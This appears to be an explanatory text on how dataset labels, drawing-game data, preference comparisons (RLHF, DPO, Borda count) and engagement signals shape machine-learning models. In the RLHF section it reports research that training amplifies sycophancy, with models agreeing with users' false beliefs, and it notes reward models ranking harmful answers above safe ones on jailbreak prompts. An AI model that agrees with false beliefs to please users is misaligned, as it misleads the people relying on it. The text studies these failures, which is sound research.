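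Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for mistakes in ten widely used datasets. Software used a model's predictions to flag doubtful labels, and five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged picture. A label counted as wrong unless at least three of them chose it as the only correct one. On ImageNet, 2,916 of 5,440 flagged labels counted as wrong, which is 5.8% of the validation set. For 597 of these, most workers thought that the original label and the software's suggestion both applied, so the original was incomplete rather than false. The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%, and could be higher because nobody checked the labels the software hadn't flagged.

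In the most recent and most thorough audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators go through all 50,000 pictures. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. They counted 4,150 pictures whose label did not fit but that did fit another category, and 1,886 that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of all pictures had more than one valid label. The error rate is double Northcutt's partly because people looked at every picture and revised the definitions of categories as they went, deciding, for instance, whether a toy gun is a gun.

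Ordinary workers could not have avoided some of the mistakes. One "Saharan horned viper" was actually a sidewinder, an almost identical snake, and the annotators could confirm this only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Software now helps with such cases. In an earlier study by the same group, annotators rechecked difficult pictures where OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and accepted its answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues conclude that a model like this labels better than an untrained crowd, so the ImageNet team's original reason for hiring a crowd no longer holds. They also conclude that trained people working with a model do better than either.

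Models also learn the biases of the labelling procedure. More than three quarters of the pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match the original ImageNet label about 30% of the time. Two leading models matched it 71% of the time, so they had learned which of several correct labels was usually used in ImageNet.

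The 2026 audit also suggests that models learn the errors in their training labels. On pictures with one valid label, EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 92% and the general-purpose GPT-5.4 scored 78%. On the 2,763 of these pictures whose original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 did better, scoring 46% to EVA-02's 36%, probably because EVA-02 had learned to repeat the labeling mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues had already found that larger models reproduced such errors more than smaller ones did, although correcting the test labels did not change the models' overall ranking.

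### Where the skew comes from

Even a dataset without a single wrong label can be lopsided, because of the categories, the pictures or the people who do the labelling.

WordNet's compilers chose ImageNet's categories long before anyone planned to attach photographs to them. In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen criticised its categories for people, which included slurs. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), written partly by some of ImageNet's creators, reviewed all 2,832 of these categories. Twelve graduate students marked 1,593 as offensive or sensitive, and these contained 600,040 pictures. Of the other 1,239, only 158 named something that a photograph can show. Nobody can see whether a stranger is a philanthropist, so workers who clicked yes were relying on their own stereotypes. ImageNet's team then removed most of the person categories.

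Careful voting could not have prevented this, because the question already contained the slur. The effect on models was probably limited, because the 1,000-category set includes only three kinds of person (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). The 2026 relabelling kept those 1,000 categories, and Volkov's team acknowledges that it does not fix the problematic ones.

The supply of pictures is a separate problem from the quality of the labels. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial, on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. A system was counted as correct on a photograph if any of its top five answers was right. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with monthly incomes below $50 than for those with incomes above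 $3,500, and 15 to 20 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. The systems misidentified a bar of soap in Nepal as food, with answers that included cheese and bread.

DeVries's team found that ImageNet and two similar datasets had few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. Searching in English makes this worse, and the same search for "wedding" in Hindi returns visibly different photographs. The shortage is a plausible cause of the gap, but the team did not retrain a system on a better mix of pictures to see whether the gap closed. The systems also date from February 2019, so the figures are weak evidence about today's models. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) investigated the causes by having annotators compare about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with typical examples of each object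 and record differences in features such as pose, size and style.

The labellers are the hardest source to isolate. ImageNet's labellers came from 167 countries, but they could only accept or reject a word that someone else had chosen. The seven people who produced the 2026 labels had much more freedom, and they all came from Czechia, Ukraine, Greece or Latvia. Volkov's team admits that they had to read up on items such as the abaya, a robe worn by many Muslim women, and may have missed nuances.

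In DeVries's study, the people who judged the systems' answers all lived in the United States. The team thought this made little difference, but the labels they judged against are another problem, because Dollar Street names some things by their use. A "refrigerator" may be a pot that keeps food cool, so a system that correctly answers "pot" can be marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) therefore gives each Dollar Street picture two descriptions, one of the object and one of its use. A picture filed under "bed" can be described as both a straw mat and an object used for sleeping.

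## What do drawing games teach a machine, and about whom?

In a drawing game, the player is given a word and has to draw it, so the label exists before the example. ImageNet's workers instead judged whether an existing picture matched a word. The best-known drawing game is Quick, Draw!, which Google released in November 2016. Researchers have used its players' doodles to train software to draw and to compare how people in different countries picture the same thing. The comparison is harder to trust, because players are drawing for a program that has to recognise the result.

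### A word and twenty seconds

The game picks a random word from a fixed list, such as "fish", and gives the player 20 seconds to draw it. A neural network guesses aloud as she draws, and the round ends early if it guesses the word. Google is open about wanting the drawings. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) quotes part of the game's invitation: "Help teach it by adding your drawings to the world's largest doodling dataset".

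Google's *The Quick, Draw! Dataset* describes what the company stores for each drawing. One example record contains the word "nose", the country code for the United Arab Emirates, a time on 1 March 2017 and a note that the network guessed correctly. It also lists the strokes as pen positions, each with the milliseconds since the first, so a researcher can see the order and direction in which the player drew. The record has a number for the drawing but none for the player, and it doesn't include age, sex or device.

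The label can still be wrong, since some players run out of time and others write the word instead of drawing it.

The public set has 50 million drawings in 345 categories, a small part of what Google collected. *Exploring and Visualizing an Open Global Dataset* (Jana and Lovejoy, 2017) reports that by August 2017, 20 million people had made 800 million drawings, or about 40 each. Pera's team worked with 2.6 billion drawings from the game's first three years, which it received under a non-disclosure agreement.

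### How Sketch-RNN learned to draw

Most image software works with grids of pixels. Ha and Eck (2017), in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, instead trained a model called Sketch-RNN on the pen's movements. Each step of a drawing records how far the pen moved and whether it then stays on the paper, lifts or stops for good. An equals sign, starting at its top left corner with the pen down, would look like this:

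| Step | Distance right | Distance down | Pen after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | Lifts |
| 2 | −40 | 10 | On the paper |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | Lifts |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Drawing finished |

From the steps so far, the model estimates the probability of each pen state and where the next point is likely to fall. It estimates the point's position by adding up 20 bell-shaped curves, because after a cat's head some players draw an ear and others an eye, and a single curve would put the pen somewhere in between. Training works much as it did for the dog photographs in the first section, with a high penalty when the model gave a low probability to what the player did next.

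To make a new drawing, the model picks the next step at random according to its own probabilities, adds it to the drawing and repeats. It can also start from a person's unfinished sketch and generate several endings. Ha and Eck used 70,000 training drawings per category and usually trained on one category at a time.

A fuller version of the model compresses a drawing into 128 numbers and redraws it from them. When Ha and Eck gave the cat model a cat's face with three eyes, it drew a face with two. When they gave it a toothbrush, it drew a toothbrush shape with cat features such as ears or whiskers. The model had learned what players' drawings of cats have in common, and it made every drawing more like them.

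How strongly the model pulls drawings toward the typical is partly a design choice. Training adds a second penalty that keeps the 128 numbers close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that a point between two drawings also gives a sensible drawing. With that penalty at full weight, a model given a rabbit with a pig's mouth and tail left out the pig parts. At a quarter of the weight, its drawings came closer to including them but were less coherent. For harder subjects such as mermaids and frogs, the model tended to draw smooth, rounded lines that looked like an average of many sketches. Ha and Eck thought a model of this kind might help teach students to draw, in which case the students would be learning from an average of other people's drawings.

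### Circles, sockets and sandwiches

The stroke records let journalists at Quartz study the direction in which people draw circles, which a finished picture doesn't show. *How do you draw a circle?* (2017) used 119,000 circles from 148 countries and compared the 66 countries with more than 100 circles each. Most of the world draws circles counterclockwise. Japan and Taiwan were the only places where most circles were drawn clockwise.

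| Place | Circles drawn counterclockwise | Writing system |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 95% | Latin alphabet |
| United States | 86% | Latin alphabet |
| Hong Kong | 82% | Based on Chinese |
| South Korea | 72% | Hangul, whose circles go counterclockwise |
| Thailand | 64% | Thai, with more clockwise loops than counterclockwise ones |
| Japan | 20% | Japanese, whose curves mostly go clockwise |

Quartz argues that children learn the direction when they learn to write. The triangles support this better than the circles do. South Koreans draw circles in the same direction as Americans, but they drew 90% of their one-stroke triangles counterclockwise, as in Japan, while Americans drew little more than half that way. Stroke order predicts both South Korean results, since Hangul's circles go counterclockwise and scripts in the Chinese tradition draw the diagonal that slopes down to the left first.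 Quartz also cites a 1997 study in which about half of 62 Japanese first-graders drew circles clockwise, as did nearly all sixth-graders. American children's habits hardly changed between the same grades.

Hong Kong doesn't fit the pattern, as Quartz acknowledges. Israel is also a difficult case, because 70% of Israeli participants in a 1973 study drew circles clockwise, but most of the game's circles from Israel went counterclockwise. One possible reason is that the game was available only in English when these circles were drawn, so its players in both places may have had more practice than usual with Latin letters.

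Other differences come from the objects themselves. *Forma Fluens*, by Martino, Strobelt and Cornec, overlays thousands of drawings of power outlets and finds that players mostly draw the socket of the country they are in. Traffic lights usually hang horizontally in drawings from Japan and Taiwan and vertically elsewhere. A snowman has two balls in Japan, India and South Korea, and three in most other places. Lidayan's *Analyzing Sketches Around the World with sketch-rnn* uses Ha and Eck's model to compare countries. It gives the example of a sandwich, which a Swede may draw open and a South Korean may draw with pickled cucumber.

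Some of these differences come from the everyday objects around the players rather than from culture. A British player who draws a socket with three holes is remembering the sockets at home, so we can learn little from the drawing about how she thinks.

In *Exploring cultural variation in the emotional expressivity of online drawings*, Thomas, Al-Shehhi and colleagues examined 4,869 drawings of fish from six countries. Players in the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia, which the researchers class as individualist, drew smiling or frowning fish more often than players in Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which they class as collectivist. The first group was also more likely to add surroundings such as seaweed and bubbles. The researchers connect this to earlier work on how openly people in different cultures show emotion.

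Another possible explanation is that the round stops when the network recognises the fish. Pera's team warns that this can cut off details before the player draws them. If the network recognised Japanese fish sooner than American ones, Japanese players would have had less time to add a smile, even if they wanted to. Comparing only drawings that took equally long would partly test this.

### Do drawings show more than words?

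Pera and colleagues used the full collection to ask whether drawings reveal differences between countries that language models miss. Software turned each drawing into 384 numbers describing how it looks, then grouped similar drawings. Most words had a few common versions, with a median of two. Doughnuts had one, and pizza had two, the slice and the whole pie.

The team then measured how strongly each country favours each version. If players in one country draw 600 slices and 400 whole pizzas, and everyone else splits evenly, the odds of a slice are 1.5 in that country and 1 elsewhere, an odds ratio of 1.5. Two countries count as similar if their ratios are similar across many words. To compare the drawings with language, the team translated the 344 words into each country's main language and measured how close together a language model placed the translations. It then checked both measures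 of similarity against differences in values recorded by the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The drawings matched the survey 32% more closely than the words did.

That figure comes from the analysis that started with the 100 countries with the most drawings, 51 of which had matching survey data. The advantage shrank to about 4% when the analysis started with the top 50 countries, and about 3% with the top 25. The test also put word similarity at a disadvantage because it assigned each country only one language. The United States and Australia, for example, had exactly the same word similarity to Italy. So the study gives good evidence that drawings vary by region in ways that word lists miss, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on which countries are included.

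The language models in this study only supplied distances between words. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, tested image generation directly, though without the game's drawings. He used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate 2,060 pictures of people of 206 nationalities doing everyday activities. In 28.4% of the pictures, the person wore traditional clothes, which were sometimes impractical for the activity. The doodles could be a useful comparison because people in each country drew their own sandwiches and sockets, whereas an image generator may draw an outsider's idea of the place.

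### Whose drawings are they?

*Forma Fluens* reports that 45% of the drawings in the public set come from the United States, 7% from the United Kingdom and 4% from Canada. The larger collection is only slightly more balanced, with 41.3% from the United States. If Sketch-RNN's random sample has the same mix as the public set, about 31,500 of the 70,000 drawings in each category are American.

At its normal setting, Sketch-RNN should produce each style about as often as players drew it. Users can get neater drawings by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the model stick to the most likely next step. A style that makes up just under half of the training drawings could then appear nearly every time.

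Jana and Lovejoy, who worked at Google, noticed the imbalance early. They sorted the drawings by country with a tool called Facets and saw that the United States and Europe dominated. They attributed this to the game being only in English, planned to add languages, and suggested giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Pera's team did something similar by using at most 10,000 drawings per word from any country.

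Reweighting can't fix the word list, which Google wrote. The list includes "church" but no mosque or temple, and "bread" but no rice. It has a fork, a knife and a spoon but no chopsticks, and a baseball bat but no cricket bat. A player in Cairo can add a drawing of a church to the data, but not one of a mosque. ImageNet, which took its categories from a dictionary, had the same problem.

The country code is also a rough guide to who drew something. Google infers the country from the internet connection, so a Korean student in Texas counts as American. Differences between countries can also reflect device or age, if players in one country mostly draw with a finger on a phone and those in another with a mouse in a classroom. The review *Deep learning for studying drawing behavior* calls the set highly promising for studying cultural differences, but lists the lack of data on players' age and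 sex among the set's limitations. Martino, Strobelt and Cornec, who compared only the 34 countries with at least 1,000 drawings in every category, say that 1,000 drawings do not represent a nation.

This casts more doubt on some findings than on others. A mix of phones and computers could easily affect how much detail people put into a fish, but it could hardly make British players draw three-pin sockets.

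### Drawing for the classifier

Players in the ESP Game had to guess what another person would type, while Quick, Draw! players have to guess what a network trained on earlier players' drawings will recognise.

Jana and Lovejoy give the clearest example, a set of more than 115,000 shoe drawings in which one sneaker-like style was far more common than any other. The network learned to recognise only that style as a shoe. They attribute this to the imbalance in the drawings, but the network's own guesses may have added to that imbalance.

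Suppose 1,000 players get the word "shoe", and 900 draw a sneaker and 100 a high heel. The network recognises 90% of the sneakers and 30% of the heels. If a researcher keeps only the recognised drawings, 810 sneakers and 30 heels remain, so the share of heels drops from 10% to 3.6%. Pera's collection likewise contains only drawings that the network recognised. The public set also includes the unrecognised drawings, labelled as such.

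Players may also change what they draw. Someone whose heel wasn't recognised may draw a sneaker next time, or switch to one halfway through when the guesses go wrong. If half of the people who would have drawn heels do this, there are 950 sneakers and 50 heels, and the network recognises 855 of the sneakers and 15 of the heels. Heels are now 1.7% of the recognised drawings. A network trained on those will probably get worse at heels, which gives the next players even more reason to draw sneakers. If Google also trains on the failed drawings, the filter does no harm, but the switching still does, because the heels that players decided not to draw aren't in any dataset.

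In November 2016, the month the game came out, a British player complained online that it had not recognised a drawing of a three-pin socket. Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018) cite this complaint in *Fairness GAN* and treat power outlets as a category where the game did badly with British drawings and well with Canadian and American ones. They trained a new classifier to predict whether the game would accept a drawing. Among drawings that the game had accepted, the classifier wrongly rejected 7.2% of the British ones and 1.9% of the Canadian ones, so software trained on the game's judgements also put British players at a disadvantage.

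To try to fix this, they generated a fairer set of artificial drawings and trained the classifier on them, which cut the error rates to 3.5% and 1.1%. But the classifier also accepted more drawings that the game had rejected, and the artificial British sockets looked more Canadian.

The same study suggests that the loop is weaker than my example with shoes might imply.

The average recognised drawing from Britain still shows a square three-pin socket, so the network did learn that style. The average unrecognised drawing from either country has no clear shape, so many failures were probably just bad drawings. Nobody outside Google can measure how often players switch, because the public records don't show which drawings came from the same person.

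Newer models are trained on more heavily filtered drawings. In *PenGPT*, Greydanus (2026) kept only 252,148 of the 50.4 million public drawings, or 0.5%, to train a successor to Sketch-RNN that draws from a typed description.

| Filter | Drawings left |
|---|---|
| Public set | 50.4 million |
| The game recognised it, and the amount of ink and number of strokes are within set limits | 20.0 million |
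| A second classifier names it with at least 50% confidence | 14.1 million |
| It is among the best in its category by a quality score | 252,148 |

The quality score comes from software that imitates the ratings of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which judged 12,704 drawings on how recognisable, complete and well proportioned they were. The filters remove a lot of scribbles. In a blind comparison, Claude gave the kept drawings an average of 6.2 out of 10 and random ones 3.9, though its own earlier ratings had shaped the selection. Greydanus balanced the drawings across the 345 categories but not across countries, so a drawing of an unusual shoe or socket now has to pass the game's network, a classifier trained on the game's drawings and the software that imitates Claude's ratings before a model can learn from it.

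## How does a choice between two answers change a model?

One word is enough to label a picture of a shoe, but most requests to a chatbot have many acceptable answers, and no single word separates the good ones from the bad. Developers therefore show people two or more answers to the same request and ask which they prefer. The records of these choices are called *preference data*. A company can use them to make a language model give the favoured kind of answer more often, and a slight preference can produce a much larger change in the model.

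### Why compare answers instead of scoring them?

Two annotators can agree that one answer is better than the other even if they would mark them differently. If they gave each answer a mark out of ten, one person's 7 might be another person's 5, and anyone's standards could drift over a long day of marking.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari video games. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The team found that it was much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. People can also easily recognise a good backflip, even though it is hard to write a formula for one. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than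 an hour.

In one test the team replaced the people with a program that knew the true score of every clip, so human inconsistency could not affect the results. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the scores, probably because the scores varied widely in size. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

A comparison also leaves out how much better one answer is. An annotator records the same preference for answer A whether they find it slightly smoother or think answer B could get somebody hurt.

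*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) used the method to turn GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons and is quicker than judging each pair separately. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

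### From choices to scores

A reward model trained on these choices gives each answer a score, *r*. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

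The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. For each recorded choice, training computes the penalty −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected) and adjusts the parameters to lower it, much as it did for the dog photographs in the first section. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

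Suppose many people compare answers A and B, and 52.4% prefer A. This figure comes from a word-choice experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025). The total penalty is lowest when the formula predicts that same percentage, which happens when A's score is higher than B's by log(0.524 ÷ 0.476), or about 0.096. Adding 5 points to both scores would leave the prediction unchanged, because it depends only on the gap between them.

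Most real pairs get only a few judgements, so the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by leaving some contractors out of the training data. The reward models predicted the excluded contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors in the training data.

### From scores to a habit

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With nothing to hold it back, this process would end with the model giving its single top-scoring answer every time, a result that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training maximises

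average reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the answers that the new model gives. The number β sets the penalty for this distance, so the larger β is, the more a change must increase the reward to be worth making. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and distance, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(*r* ÷ β). The odds of A against B are then multiplied by exp(gap ÷ β).

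For the gap of 0.096, this gives the following results if the starting model was equally likely to give A or B.

| β | Odds of A against B multiplied by | Share of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 99.99% |

At β = 1 the model would reproduce the annotators' split. But *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At those settings, a slight preference among annotators becomes a strong one in the model's output. In the paper's example, people hardly distinguish between two synonyms, but the trained model would use one of them nearly all the time. If people were split exactly evenly, training would change nothing, but a large set of real choices will rarely be that even.

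The example is simplified. If the starting model gave A only 1% of the time, multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise that to 2.6%. Developers also often rescale the rewards, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the strength of the push depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on β. Training may stop well short of the theoretical optimum. Real answers differ in many ways at once, and a reward model could easily miss a gap of 0.096 or produce one by mistake. If the 52.4% came from 1,000 comparisons, its margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. The multipliers are predictions of the standard theory, and nobody has measured them in a particular chatbot.

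The same mechanism can strengthen any trait that a reward model favours. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that training makes a trait more common if the starting model's answers with that trait tend to earn more reward than its other answers. The effect is largest when the starting model is about equally likely to give either kind of answer, and almost disappears when it nearly always gives one kind. They studied agreement with a user's false belief and found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that the model's behaviour drifted in every set-up they tried.

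Developers sometimes want amplification. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that if half of all people believe a misconception, a model should not repeat it in half of its answers. Amplification works like a majority vote, which removes the mistakes some annotators make but also removes variety when annotators disagree because their tastes differ.

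### Skipping the reward model

RLHF needs a separate reward model, and the language model has to keep writing new answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid both, called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). They started from the formula for the best possible balance, which links rewards to probabilities, and solved it for the rewards. The gap between two rewards equals β times the logarithm of how much the odds of A against B have changed. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

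P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × log(new odds of A against B ÷ old odds)).

The formula no longer contains the rewards, so a developer can adjust the language model directly until the formula predicts the annotators' choices. If 52.4% prefer A and β is 0.1, the formula predicts this when the odds of A have risen by a factor of 2.6, just as in RLHF. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat standard RLHF at controlling the sentiment of a text, summarising and replying to a single message.

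*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains that DPO is less reliable for answers the starting model almost never gives, because it has to divide by a probability close to zero. Separate reward models are also still used. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that Meta trained one with the Bradley-Terry formula to judge the helpfulness of a chatbot it tested on live users.

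### When people disagree

OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons, even after a screening test and training. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer one score for everybody, so fitting it to conflicting choices works like taking a vote.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. B loses to A, but everyone prefers it to C, so its average is (40% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 70%. C's average is 20%.

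A wins every majority vote, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, which give these predictions:

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can match all three percentages. Training instead raises or lowers each answer's score until its predicted wins add up to its actual wins. A's two predicted win rates average 60% and B's average 70%, as in the data, even though each prediction is wrong. An answer with a higher score has a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by average win rate.

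*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this in general for data that mixes people with different preferences. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which a voter's last choice gets no points, the second-to-last gets one, and so on. With 100 voters, B gets 140 points, A 120 and C 40. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics behind the result to a 1929 article by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

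At β = 0.1, RLHF then multiplies the odds of B against A by about 21, even though most people prefer A. If annotators had never seen C, the same training would have multiplied the odds of A against B by 58.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate score for every answer. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, because of this, a simple reward model will for some sets of answers give the lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers.

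### Is the Borda count a defect?

B could be the right winner, because 40% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. A company that offers one chatbot to everyone might reasonably prefer B for that reason. Critics of the Borda count object that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

A more serious problem is that the winner depends on which other answers are in the comparison. Nobody's favourite is C, but including it makes B win. Language models also produce many near-copies of the same answer, which can shift the win rates even when people's preferences stay the same. If the set contains two versions of C that people treat alike, B's average win rate rises from 70% to 80% while A's stays at 60%.

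The rule also rewards dishonest rankings. If A's supporters pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, the average win rates would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win. A contractor paid by the task has little reason to do this, but an organised group of users might have more.

Small choices in handling the data can also change the rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's answer. In the example, the data would then record that A beats both rivals, and A would get the highest score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a similar result for data in which only one person judges each pair. But that person may belong to the 40%, so the recorded winner may not be the majority's choice.

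Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right way to handle disagreement between annotators depends on their role, including whether they have any authority to decide. Keeping only the majority's answer can make sense if they are judging a fact. If the aim is to measure a community's standards, the developer also wants to know what percentage of annotators chose each answer.

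Some failures that researchers blame on the Borda count would happen under majority rule too. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a university admissions chatbot whose users are mostly rich. These users slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help poorer American students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. If 80% of users each lost 1 point of benefit from the information and 20% gained 10, showing it would raise the average by 1.2 points. Majority rule would still leave it out, as would the Borda count, because the two always agree when there are only two options. Both fail here because comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

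### Proposed remedies

One approach is to estimate how widely people's opinions of an answer vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested them on a public dataset in which annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, with no labels to show the reward model which was which. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. The best of the new models did so on 13% when it scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. Most of the improvement came from using the bottom of the range, because the same model did worse than the ordinary one when it used its average score. The team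 did not train a chatbot on these rewards.

A developer can also fit separate rewards for different groups. Two reward models with weights of 60% and 40% would reproduce every percentage in the A, B, C example, which no single reward model can do. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each annotator a personal mixture of a few shared reward functions, so adding a new person takes only a few comparisons. It combines this with voting rules. The developer still has to decide whose reward to use for a given answer. A chatbot could show several answers or let users choose, but Halpern and colleagues note that matching each user's preferences may reinforce the views people already hold.

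Fitting separate rewards also requires better records. If each annotator makes one comparison and the result is an even split, nobody can tell whether everyone is indifferent or two groups strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues review work showing that, under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the groups. How long people take to answer may also show how much they care.

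Other researchers would replace the voting rule. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows in experiments that changing the formula for the training penalty produces different classical voting rules, so a developer can choose one deliberately. *Nash learning* replaces single scores with a search for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. In the example, it would always give A, which satisfies the majority and leaves 40% of people with their last choice. When the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it varies its answers. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that Nash learning has the best possible worst case for average satisfaction among methods that use only anonymous comparisons. The worst case for RLHF without the distance penalty is at least about twice as bad. These are theoretical limits, so they are little help in predicting how an ordinary chatbot would differ.

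*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a more specific fix for near-copies, which is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the set. In a test with language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed the ordinary reward model's scores significantly more than the weighted model's. Someone still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

Under any of these voting rules, a small β can still turn a modest preference into a near-certainty. Slocum and colleagues address this by splitting the distance penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that rewards it for varying its answers. In theory, the right setting makes the model's answers match the annotators' percentages, but the best results came from settings between that and ordinary training, because quality eventually fell as variety increased.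 On hard school maths problems with 128 attempts each, the method beat ordinary DPO by 10%, since varied attempts are more likely to include one that works. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

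## How do likes, edits and complaints train a system already in use?

Once a system has users, its developer can collect training data without hiring annotators. Users like a post, delete a suggested line of code or tell a chatbot that it has misread the question. These reactions come from the people the product is for, and they far outnumber the labels that annotators could supply. But nobody asked these users a question, so their reactions are harder to interpret than an annotator's choice between two answers.

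### What a feed learns from a reply

Social media companies were training models on users' reactions long before ChatGPT. A typical feed predicts what a user will do with each available post, uses those predictions to score the posts, and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. In April 2023 Twitter's software, trained with users' past behaviour as labels, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and spending at least two minutes on a tweet.

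In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed together. For each tweet, they rated the emotions it expressed and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

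The team measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings normally vary. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility between political camps (0.24), and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). Participants wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent ones (0.18). Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so at least for politics, time spent is a poor guide to what people say they want.

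Milli's team also used the answers to build a feed of the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan. It was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side; attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The pool was small and engagement ranking had picked half of it, so a platform with thousands of posts to choose from might do better. The study can't show whether people would keep using such a feed.

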